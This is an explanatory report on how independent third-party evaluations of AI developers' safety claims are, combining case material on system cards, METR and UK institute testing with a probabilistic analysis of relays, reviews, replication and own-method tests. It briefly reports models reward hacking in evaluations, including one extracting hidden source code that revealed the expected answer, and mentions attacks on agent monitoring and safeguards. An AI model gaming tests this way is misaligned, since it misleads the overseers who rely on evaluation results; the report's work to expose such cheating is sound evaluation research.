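# Independence of Third-Party Evaluations of AI Safety Claims

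## Safety claims, developers and outside evaluators

In AI safety, third-party evaluation means that people outside an AI developer check its claims about the dangers of its models. A safety claim is a statement that a model lacks a dangerous capability or tendency, or that a safeguard works. A third-party evaluator is anyone outside the developer who assesses its models, evidence or practices. The field is young. The UK government's AI Security Institute has been building its testing team since November 2023, and METR, a non-profit that studies how far AI systems can work on their own, became a separate organisation in December 2023. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) nonetheless found many open questions about the state of the science and the field's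 independence.

### From an internal test to the public

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI launched two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, roughly the ability to do the research that leads to better AI, and rated Sol below that level. High is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, and sits below another threshold called Critical. The Sol rating is a good example of a safety claim because OpenAI is asserting that a capability falls below a threshold that OpenAI itself set.

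A safety claim starts inside the company that develops the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of developers, describes a process in which internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards suffice, and outsiders may complement their work at either stage. The developer then publishes its conclusion in a system card, which reports the tests and safeguards for a model it releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one section on the evaluations behind the High rating for self-improvement and a separate one for "additional informational assessments". The morning after the card's release, EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), reported the ratings to a general readership and correctly attributed them to the card. Three days later, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the card part by part in *GPT-6.2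 Astra and Sol*, but all three publications relied on the same set of tests.

System cards also include results from outsiders. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, points to a test by the firm Sequitur Research of how much simulated laboratory work Astra can do alone, which appears alongside tests that OpenAI made itself. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports cyber tests by the UK institute alongside five of its own. Anthropic also says in the card that the model has "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. A hasty reader may attribute these claims about weapons to the UK institute as well.

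The other main way developers make safety claims is the risk report, a written argument, with evidence, about how much risk their models pose. Anthropic published one in February 2026 that covered, among other things, the danger that its models might automate AI research.

### How a capability test works

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute's staff first map routes to harm, for instance from skill at coding to an attack on critical infrastructure, and then look for tasks that correspond to the steps. Nobody can safely test the harm itself, so many tasks are proxies, and domain experts have to confirm that they are good ones. Some tasks are questions, and others are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find an item hidden in a target computer system.

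The model attempts these tasks through a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let it act over many steps. OpenAI, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), notes that a harness that preserves the state of the work and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler setup. In a cyber test that OpenAI cites, the UK institute found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance. Weak elicitation is the main risk for a claim that a model lacks some ability, because the model may fail in the test and then succeed for somebody who tries harder.

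Each attempt is recorded step by step in a transcript of what the model wrote and did, and a grader gives the attempt a mark. For a capture-the-flag task, a simple program can check whether the model has the flag. For open-ended answers, the institute uses a language model that marks against a rubric from experts, after calibrating it against the marks of human graders. The evaluators then combine the marks into a score and compare it with a baseline, which may come from other models or from people, either novices or experts depending on the danger in question. They tune the harness on a separate set of tasks from those that count towards the score, which would otherwise be too high.

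People need to read the transcripts of a model's test runs to check its evaluation results. METR reports many of its results as a "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earned credit without the intended work, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

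METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. All three estimates used the same transcripts and differed only in how the cheating attempts were scored. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

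The last step is to compare the score with the threshold. The UK institute aims to define in advance which results would count as crossing it. Practice can be looser, as in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, which had expert teams work through scenarios with the model's help. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have led to a different one. The complaint is fair, because without such a number an outsider can check the scores but not the conclusion Anthropic drew from them.

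### Why outsiders are wanted, and who they are

When a developer tests its own model, it makes all of these choices itself, and it has an interest in the result. A model above the threshold needs more safeguards and perhaps a later release. This interest can affect the result even if nobody cheats, because a team with a launch date and a welcome low score has less reason to keep improving the harness than a team with an alarming score.

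At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues add that publishing more would not solve this problem, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to see the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest of their own. A writer in Tech Policy Press compares AI with medicines, which companies must test in clinical trials within a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. This comparison supports outside rules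 for testing more than outside testing, because drug companies still run the trials themselves.

Other reasons for outside evaluation don't involve distrust of the developer. The UK institute argues that outsiders can give a fuller picture of a model's abilities and weaknesses than the developer gets alone, and that a state body can use national security knowledge to design its tests.

In late 2026 the outside evaluators fall roughly into three groups. Among the independent research organisations METR is prominent: its own list of publications|METR

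 for 2026 includes pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and attacks lasting several weeks on the systems with which Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own AI agents. Apollo Research specialises in whether models might work covertly against their developers' intentions.

Government bodies are another group. The UK institute designs, runs and scores its own tests. Human experts took five months to build and secure one of them, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. Christina Knight told Lawfare that the US AI Safety Institute grew out of the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

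Gray Swan, a specialist firm, publishes ratings of models from many developers on 17 indicators. It says it pays for these public tests itself and keeps editorial control. UA.News, in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, also reports that the firm has developed 12 safety tests jointly with Nvidia, whose models it rates.

What outside evaluators can do depends heavily on the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) adds that until recently outside evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before release. A developer can also refuse access altogether. Anthropic did not let the UK institute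 test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, Ticong reported in September 2026 in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

A few evaluators gained wider access that autumn. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees began working inside Anthropic in October, with access close to that of its own risk staff. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz judged that these agreements fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

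### Two questions about independence

"Independent evaluation" can mean two things, and much confusion comes from running them together. Independence of the evaluator is freedom from interests in, and control by, the developer whose claim is at issue. Independence of the evidence is the degree to which a second result could be right where the first was wrong, because the two do not share sources of error. (How much such a result adds is a question of probability.)

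METR, an outside evaluator, relied partly on the developer's evidence when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. Although its own measurement had proved fragile, METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If OpenAI had got those scores wrong, METR's conclusion would have been based partly on incorrect data. METR's independence was also limited because OpenAI held publication approval, a contractual right to review, change or block what an evaluator publishes. METR states that it altered no conclusion as a result.

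Goodfire's work at OpenAI is closer to the reverse. The firm uses its own platform to analyse the internals of models during training, which can find faults that OpenAI's tests would miss. But its researchers work at OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their "primary audience" is OpenAI's own research staff. This working relationship is close enough that its terms are worth asking about.

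The kind of work done bears mainly on the evidence, and four terms will serve to describe it:

- A relay is anyone who passes on another party's result without checking it, as EconoTimes did with OpenAI's ratings.
- A review is an examination of the developer's evidence and reasoning without running its tests again; when METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it put more than two dozen questions to the company.
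- Replication is running the developer's own test again, by its method, to see whether the result recurs.
- An own-method test is one that the evaluator designed or chose, ran and scored itself, such as Zero Energy.

"Relay" is a working term in this report, not an established one. OpenAI, for example, sorts its outside collaborations into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject experts. The term is useful because a relay cannot vouch for a result. Vouching for a result means stating on one's own authority that it is correct, after doing work that could have shown it to be wrong.

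Even good work of this kind does not certify that a system is safe. The AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons*, before it was renamed in February 2025, that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give confident assurance of safety. It admitted that it was far from able to claim that its elicitation came close to what a well-motivated user could achieve. Evidence from 2026 gives little reason to revise that judgment. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on a marking rule, and Brundage and colleagues hold that the two highest of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible.

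Outside tests provide stronger evidence when they find a capability than when they don't. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated Zero Energy network in all 12 of its full attempts. This shows considerable skill at attack, but it does not prove that Astra could breach any protected company, because the network had no active defenders, the model ran without its public safeguards, and a technical error gave it extra access at the start. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test, which shows only that this model did not get in with that harness and budget.

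## What a repeated result adds to the evidence

The system card, the news item and the commentary on GPT-6.2 Astra all relied on one set of tests. Three separate sets would have supported OpenAI's rating more strongly. How much more strongly depends on the work that went into the news item and the commentary, and can be calculated using probability theory.

The argument comes from the philosophy of testimony. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) considers how a layperson who cannot judge a subject directly should choose between experts who disagree. Goldman gives two cases against counting how many other experts side with each. In one, a guru has followers who believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them know no more than he does. In the other, several people repeat a rumour they all accepted uncritically, so hearing it from a second, third and fourth person does not make it more credible.

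A follower who always agrees with the guru is exactly as reliable as the guru, as Goldman points out, so the problem with followers and gossips isn't simply that they are unreliable. If the guru is right nine times in ten, so is every follower, but no follower disagrees with him the one time he is wrong.

### The ratio that measures a second report

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. Dividing the one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio. For a first report that endorses a claim, it is:

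P(first report | claim true) / P(first report | claim false)

The vertical bar means "given". When a second report endorses the same claim, this number is multiplied by another:

P(second report | first report, claim true) / P(second report | first report, claim false)

A blind follower repeats the guru's opinion whether it is true or false, so the top and bottom of this second fraction are both 1. Multiplying by the fraction therefore changes nothing.

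Goldman shows that followers who repeat a source only some of the time add no evidence either. Whether they repeat 80% of its claims or 40%, the fraction still equals 1 as long as the percentage is the same for true and false claims. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A news outlet that covers 40% of system cards is one too if it picks them by how famous the model is and not by how sound the tests are. It only relays the ratings, even though nobody could predict which ones it will report.

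A second report adds something only if the fraction is greater than 1, and Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may reach a conclusion without relying on the first, as when two people witness the same event or run separate experiments. Or the second person may listen to the first one's reasons, think of objections that the first never considered, and find that the objections fail. An evaluator who tests a claim with their own method does the former, while one who reviews the developer's reasons does the latter. Either way, the evaluator could have rejected a claim that the developer wrongly accepted.

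Two good tests of the same model will usually agree because both measure what the model can do, so their agreement doesn't suggest that they share an error. The relevant kind of independence is conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of the other. If it does help, the tests have something else in common, such as tasks, a harness or a grader.

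John Pollock, a fellow philosopher, suggested to Goldman that we may presume there is no such link until we find evidence of one. Goldman rejected this presumption because people in the same field very often take their views from the same third party. The presumption looks no safer in a field as small as AI evaluation.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer claims that its model is below a danger threshold, and an outsider gives this claim a probability of 0.70 before any testing. The developer then runs a test, which the model passes if it scores below the threshold. The model passes with probability 0.95 if the claim is true. It passes with probability 0.30 if the claim is false, because the test can miss a capability that the model has.

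The test gives a pass. There are two ways in which this could have come about:

- The claim is true and the test gives a pass: 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665.
- The claim is false and the test gives a pass anyway: 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.090.

The probability of the claim is now 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.090) = 0.88.

A news outlet then repeats the result. The outlet was as likely to repeat a mistaken pass as a correct one, so the ratio of the two products doesn't change and the probability stays at 0.88.

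Suppose instead that an outside evaluator runs a different test of equal quality that shares no source of error with the developer's, and the result is also a pass. The product for a true claim becomes 0.665 × 0.95 = 0.632, and the product for a false claim becomes 0.090 × 0.30 = 0.027. The probability that the claim is true rises to 0.632 / (0.632 + 0.027) = 0.96.

How much a replication adds also depends on where the mistaken passes come from. Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a 0.20 probability that the tasks have a design flaw that guarantees a pass. Otherwise the design is sound, but each run has a 0.125 probability of passing through chance error. A single run then gives a mistaken pass with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.30, as before.

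Two runs of this test share the design flaw but not the chance errors. If the claim is false, the probability that both runs pass is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 × 0.125 = 0.2125. After one mistaken pass, the probability of a second is 0.2125 / 0.30 = 0.71. Multiplying 0.2125 by the prior probability that the claim is false, also 0.30, gives 0.064. The corresponding product for a true claim is again 0.632. After two passes, the probability that the claim is true is therefore 0.632 / (0.632 + 0.064) = 0.91.

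| Second report | Chance of agreement if the claim is true | Chance of agreement if the claim is false | Ratio | Probability of the claim after agreement | Probability after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay that always repeats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | Cannot occur |
| Replication | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.34 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Independent test | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.17 | 0.96 | 0.35 |

The last column shows why replication is worthwhile even though a successful replication adds so little. If the second run had failed to reproduce the result, the probability of the claim would have dropped from 0.88 to 0.56. A relay cannot support a result because it has no chance of contradicting it.

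Further repetition soon stops helping. In the example, a third pass from the same test leaves the probability at 0.91, and a fourth lowers it to 0.90. A true claim should pass the test in 19 runs out of 20, but the design flaw produces a pass every time, so a long unbroken series of passes begins to suggest the flaw.

How much a replication adds depends on how much of the error the two runs share. If they shared none, the replication would raise the probability to 0.96, as much as the independent test would. If every mistaken pass came from the design flaw, the replication would add nothing. An evaluator rarely knows the share and has to estimate it from what the developer's test and the second test have in common.

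Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes an extreme case of people sharing a method. One person judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of others judge it by their strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. The one person judges a particular chicken female, and the millions judge it male. Barnett holds that an onlooker should think the two equally likely, since the millions all use the same method and so count as one. By the same reasoning, ten evaluators who ran a developer's test faultlessly would remove any doubt about how the developer ran it, but they would know no more than the developer about whether it was a good test.

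### Which errors each kind of work can catch

The four kinds of work can expose different errors in a developer's result. The entries below are based on what each kind of work involves, not on a count of errors evaluators have found.

| Error in the developer's result | Relay | Review | Replication | Own-method test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription: the published figure differs from the recorded one | No | Yes, if the reviewer sees the records | Yes, if the gap exceeds normal variation between runs | Rarely, since a different test gives a different figure |
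| Scoring: the grader marked attempts wrongly | No | Yes, if the reviewer reads the transcripts | Only if the evaluator marks the attempts afresh | Yes, if the evaluator's grader does not share the fault |
| Execution: a crash, a wrong setting, the wrong model version | No | Sometimes, from the logs | Yes, unless the evaluator copies the faulty set-up | Yes |
| Task design: the tasks do not measure the danger | No | Yes, by argument | No | Yes, if the new tasks avoid the flaw |
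| Weak elicitation: the model could have done better | No | In part: a reviewer can suspect it but not measure it | No, if the evaluator keeps the same harness and budget | Yes, if the evaluator tries harder |
| Fabricated data | No | Rarely, since invented records can be consistent | Yes | Yes, if the true result would contradict the claim |

METR's work on GPT-5.4 shows how repeating an evaluation can fail to expose a scoring error. Without the human reviewers who spotted the shortcuts, a second run of the same tasks would probably have reproduced the inflated first estimate. Repetition can also fail to expose weak elicitation. The AI Security Institute found an improvement when it raised the token budget, and no number of reruns at the lower budget would have revealed it.

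The table does not rank the kinds of work from weak to strong. A reviewer can notice, without running the model, that the tasks have little to do with the danger. An exact replication cannot reveal this, but it would expose invented figures that the reviewer might well accept. An own-method test can detect the widest range of errors, but when it contradicts the developer's result, it does not show which test is wrong or where the error lies. An evaluator with time for only one kind of work should choose the one that would catch the error that seems most likely. For a claim that a model lacks a capability, that error will often be weak elicitation.

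### When a relay does add something

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady (2006) accepts that counting how many people agree is often a bad idea, but he denies that dependent opinions are always worthless and argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. In their survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt explain the objection with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. Sensible people who know her record believe her forecasts. They may be good judges of forecasters even if they are hopeless at forecasting, and if so, their trust gives a newcomer a further reason to believe her. Coady calls this ability to recognise experts meta-expertise.

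Barnett discusses a similar point by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, using the example of a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad copies blindly, his answer adds no evidence to hers. If he first satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is, at least for an onlooker who was unsure about her. Barnett agrees, but thinks Chad's answer counts in this case because the onlooker could not be certain in advance that Chad would approve of Beth. If the onlooker could have predicted the agreement with certainty, it would add no evidence.

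These replies seem to qualify Goldman's conclusion more than they refute it. His fraction equals 1 only for someone who repeats true and false claims equally often, and a person who picks sources well does not do that. Suppose an outlet repeats 90% of developers' correct passes and only 60% of their mistaken ones. The fraction is then 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, and the outlet's report raises the 0.88 in the worked example to 0.92, slightly more than the replication achieved.

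It is hard to know whether an outlet deserves such numbers. Coady goes further and defends rumours on similar grounds. He argues that people tend to pass on only what they find plausible, so a rumour should usually grow more credible as it spreads. In a review of Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, Andrew Alexandra (2014) objects that a story can seem plausible to a group merely because it fits false beliefs the group already shares. He allows that some settings filter rumours well. Research on workplaces has found that rumours there tend to be accurate and become more so over time. Alexandra points out that colleagues have a stake in the truth, several of them usually hold relevant information, and they know who is unreliable.

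Few people who pass on AI test results can tell whether the results are correct. A journalist who has only the system card can judge whether a score looks plausible, but a low score that everybody expected will look plausible even if the test harness was broken. A person or outlet that repeats results therefore deserves weight only if it has also rejected some, and if those proved wrong more often than the ones it passed on. Without such a record, the safe assumption is a likelihood ratio of 1, which means the repetition adds no evidence.

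An evaluator who relies on a developer's figures repeats them without measuring them again. A reader who already has the benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with METR for its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol should count them once, and give separate weight to METR's own measurement and its argument from the long-term trend. METR's use of the scores adds a little more evidence if it would have refused scores that looked wrong. If an evaluator accepts a figure because the developer has been careful in the past, that acceptance is evidence about the developer's record, and only indirectly about the figure.

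### When varied evidence adds less

In the worked example, a different test strengthened the evidence much more than a repeat of the same one. Philosophers of science call the general idea the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, results from independent sources confirm a claim more than the same number of results from one source. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions to it, using a model set out in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In the model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or worthless, in which case it gives a positive reading at random, with probability a, whatever the truth. They compare two positive readings from one instrument with one positive reading from each of two instruments.

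Two instruments have the advantage of independence, but a second positive reading from the same instrument makes it less likely that the instrument is producing readings at random, which also strengthens the first reading. Bovens and Hartmann prove that two instruments do better only if (1 − r)(1 − a) is less than 1/2, where r is the probability that an instrument is reliable and a is the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive reading. A single instrument does better when it is probably unreliable and an unreliable one would seldom give a positive reading.

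For AI tests, the value of a depends on which result counts as positive. If a pass is positive, a will usually be high, because a model in a broken harness completes nothing and so appears harmless. If r is 0.3 and a is 0.9, then (1 − r)(1 − a) = 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and independent tests give stronger evidence. The likelihood ratio is about 2.2 for one pass from each of two independent tests, compared with about 1.5 for two passes from the same test.

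If the positive result is a finding that the model has the capability, a broken harness will seldom produce it. With r still at 0.3 but a at 0.1, the product is 0.63. Two findings from the same test then give a ratio of about 44, compared with about 28 for one finding from each of two tests. The exception therefore matters mainly for alarming results, where repeating the same test can be the better first step. For reassuring results, which safety claims usually rest on, the ordinary preference for a different test still holds.

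Even this assumes that faulty tests give random results, but many faults in AI tests are not random. A task that allows a shortcut will allow it again in the next run. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, shows that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are systematically biased rather than random, although this is more complicated when sources can be partly independent. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that both models also assume an unreliable instrument provides no information, whereas most flawed AI tests provide some. The formulas are therefore a poor guide to exact numbers, but they do show which features of a test to examine.

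Bovens and Hartmann also show that when one instrument checks several different consequences of a hypothesis, a second positive reading can lower the probability of the hypothesis. This happens most easily when the instrument is probably unreliable, when an unreliable instrument tends to give positive readings, and when the consequences it checks are weak evidence for the hypothesis. A developer that runs many proxy tasks through one weak harness comes close to meeting all three conditions. Each task the model fails looks like more evidence of safety, but the failures also make it more likely that no model could succeed with that harness.

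An evaluator who relies on such figures should therefore not give much weight to the number of tasks. Bovens and Hartmann also discuss calibration, which means comparing a doubtful instrument with a more reliable one. The nearest equivalent in AI testing is to run the harness on tasks that the same model has already completed in a better set-up. If the model fails those too, the fault is probably in the harness, and the developer's long list of low scores is weak evidence of what the model can do.

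## Working out who produced each finding

How much weight a finding deserves depends on who produced it, and one report often combines work by several parties. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol drew on a time horizon METR measured itself and benchmark scores OpenAI shared, so it was partly an independent test and partly a relay of OpenAI's results. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out that the UK institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards but could not properly test the final version, so only OpenAI's word supports the claim that this version blocks such attacks. It is therefore better to classify each finding separately, where a finding is a statement that could be wrong while everything else in the report is right.

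### Seven questions for each finding

Seven questions establish who produced a finding:

1. Who chose the question?
2. Who designed the test?
3. Who supplied the model, and in which version?
4. Who ran the test?
5. Who scored the attempts?
6. Who held the raw data, such as the transcripts?
7. Who drew the conclusion?

The choice of question matters because a sound test can miss the main danger. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit shows that a company's flagship product is well controlled while another, riskier system at the company goes unexamined. If the developer decided what to test, the evaluator should find out what the developer left out.

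Developers often run tests that outsiders wrote, so it is easy to confuse who designed a test with who ran it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results on ExploitBench, a benchmark by Lee and Brumley that measures how far a model gets in turning 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic ran it with Lee and Brumley's harness but raised the time limit for each attempt from 5 hours to 12. The model produced 99 complete exploits, and this result is Anthropic's own finding even though outsiders designed the test.

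Before a release, evaluators depend on the developer for access to the model, and the version they receive may differ from the one the public gets. Mowshowitz reports that METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the released one. If the stronger version lacks a dangerous capability, the weaker one probably lacks it too, but a reassuring result from a weaker version would be little evidence about a stronger one. Anthropic also used an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 for its AI research tests. Its judgment that the snapshot was representative of the final model is a separate finding, also produced by Anthropic.

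Whoever holds the transcripts controls whether anyone else can check the scores. A person who sees only a final score cannot tell what a different scoring rule would have given, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

The conclusion may come from someone who did none of the testing. In the Mythos 5.2 assessment, for example, graders gave the marks but Anthropic drew the conclusion about CB-2.

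The evaluator's own report is the best place to look for answers, because a developer's summary may leave out who did what. If the report doesn't settle a question, the next step is to ask the evaluator. Any answer still missing should be recorded as unknown, even when one party seems the obvious candidate. Evaluators who classify their own work will know most of the answers, but they should get the developer to confirm the model version in writing. Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger check, in which auditors compare statistical signatures of the model they tested with those of the model in public use.

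### From relay to own-method test

The answers place a finding on a scale with five levels, in order: relay, review, re-analysis, replication and own-method test. In re-analysis, the evaluator derives the result again from the developer's raw test data, for instance by scoring the transcripts under a different rule. This can expose scoring errors, but it cannot show what the model would have done with a better harness.

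| Who did it? | Relay | Review | Re-analysis | Replication | Own-method test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the question | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Usually the evaluator |
| Designed the test | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Evaluator designed or chose it |
| Supplied the model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless the model is public | Developer, unless the model is public |
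| Ran the test | Developer | Developer | Developer | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Scored the attempts | Developer | Developer | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Held the raw data | Developer | Developer, who may show some of it | Both | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Drew the conclusion | Developer | Developer, with the evaluator's judgment on it | Evaluator, about the result | Evaluator, about whether the result recurs | Evaluator |

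The scale orders findings by how much of the work the evaluator did, not by how much they prove.

Two publications from 2026 belong at the end of the range where evaluators use their own methods. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that the UK institute developed itself. A model acts as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and the institute observes whether it sabotages safety research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers METR's evaluations of public models, so METR had less need to trust a developer about which version it was testing.

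Many findings fall between two columns. An evaluator may run the developer's test but send the answers to the developer's grader, or design a test and let the developer run it. It is safer to put such findings in the column further left and note what the evaluator did beyond it. A label such as "Replication, scored by the developer's grader" is more informative than a column name alone.

### How the published classifications fit

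The Frontier Model Forum classifies outside assessments by purpose. One of its categories, confirmation, examines the developer's own work and takes three forms. The first, replication testing, matches what this report calls replication. The other two, methodology review and holistic review, both count as reviews on this report's scale. A methodology review checks whether the tests measure what they should, and a holistic review examines the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the decision to release. The Forum acknowledges that a methodology review cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test, and that the documents behind a holistic review describe a system as its makers intended it, which may differ from how it works. Replication is difficult because it needs a nearly identical model and complete records of the original procedure.

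The Forum's second purpose, robustness, covers assessments that use the assessors' own methods and tests in which people attack the safeguards as a criminal might. These are normally own-method tests. The results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and the Forum notes that few experts understand both elicitation and the danger in question. The Forum also allows sufficiently independent staff of the developer to carry out open-ended assessments, so a robustness finding may not come from an outsider.

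Supplementation is not rated on the scale. Outside experts lend a developer knowledge or staff for its internal assessment, but the resulting finding is still the developer's. For example, a biologist who writes half the questions for a developer's test improves the test without checking it.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) sorts the company's collaborations by what the outsiders do. In its independent evaluations, outside teams use their own methods, so these count as own-method tests, though OpenAI approves what the teams publish. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated several such evaluations on topics including scheming and offensive cyber skills. An evaluator in such a programme may have chosen the method but not the question. OpenAI's methodology reviews, such as the one for its open-weight model gpt-oss, count as reviews.

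Expert probing, OpenAI's remaining category, is harder to classify. Biology experts designed scenarios and tried them on versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent that answer any request, then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI collected their answers through surveys and used them to test its own claims about novices. Each expert's score is therefore close to a result from the evaluator's own method, but any statement about what the scores mean for the release comes from OpenAI.

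METR made a different distinction in 2025, after reviewing Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In that review, METR criticised a case that Anthropic had set out. In what METR called a holistic assessment, the outsider builds its own case for risk or safety and may start by considering different dangers. A reviewer who only criticises the developer's case can show that it fails, but is more likely to overlook a danger the developer never raised. METR also acknowledged that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith.

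An outsider's criticism of a developer's case counts as review. Building a case doesn't belong at any single point on the scale, because the case may rest on both the outsider's own tests and the developer's figures, as METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol did.

| Published category | Place on the scale |
|---|---|
| Forum: replication testing | Replication |
| Forum: methodology review, holistic review | Review |
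| Forum: open-ended assessment, adversarial testing | Own-method test, if an outsider does it |
| Forum: supplementation | None, since the finding is the developer's |
| OpenAI: independent evaluation | Own-method test |
| OpenAI: methodology review | Review |
| OpenAI: expert probing | Mixed: the experts' scores, OpenAI's conclusion |
| METR: criticising a developer's case | Review |
| METR: building its own case | Classify each finding in the case separately |

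None of the three schemes has a category for re-analysis or for relays.

### What an auditor takes on trust

The scale records who did the work behind a finding, but not how much the evaluator had to trust the company about everything else. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to address that question.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
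| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions through an interface, with safety filters on or off; some non-public information about the system | Most of the company's statements |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; internal safety documents; staff interviews | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
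| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; checks on hardware; inspections at short notice | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography |

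An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, but it will miss capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation and anything the company deliberately hides. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They can catch a company that publishes only its favourable results, but they would probably miss a secret training run. AAL-3 should detect most concealment. AAL-4 should work even against a rich and determined cheater, and Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

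These levels don't match the scale of roles. The sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks, and such a finding would normally come from an own-method test. The sample for AAL-2 is that the auditors reproduced the company's internal evaluations, which is replication. An audit can therefore include an own-method test even when the auditors take the company's word for nearly everything outside that test. A reader needs to know both the evaluator's role in producing a finding and the level of the audit.

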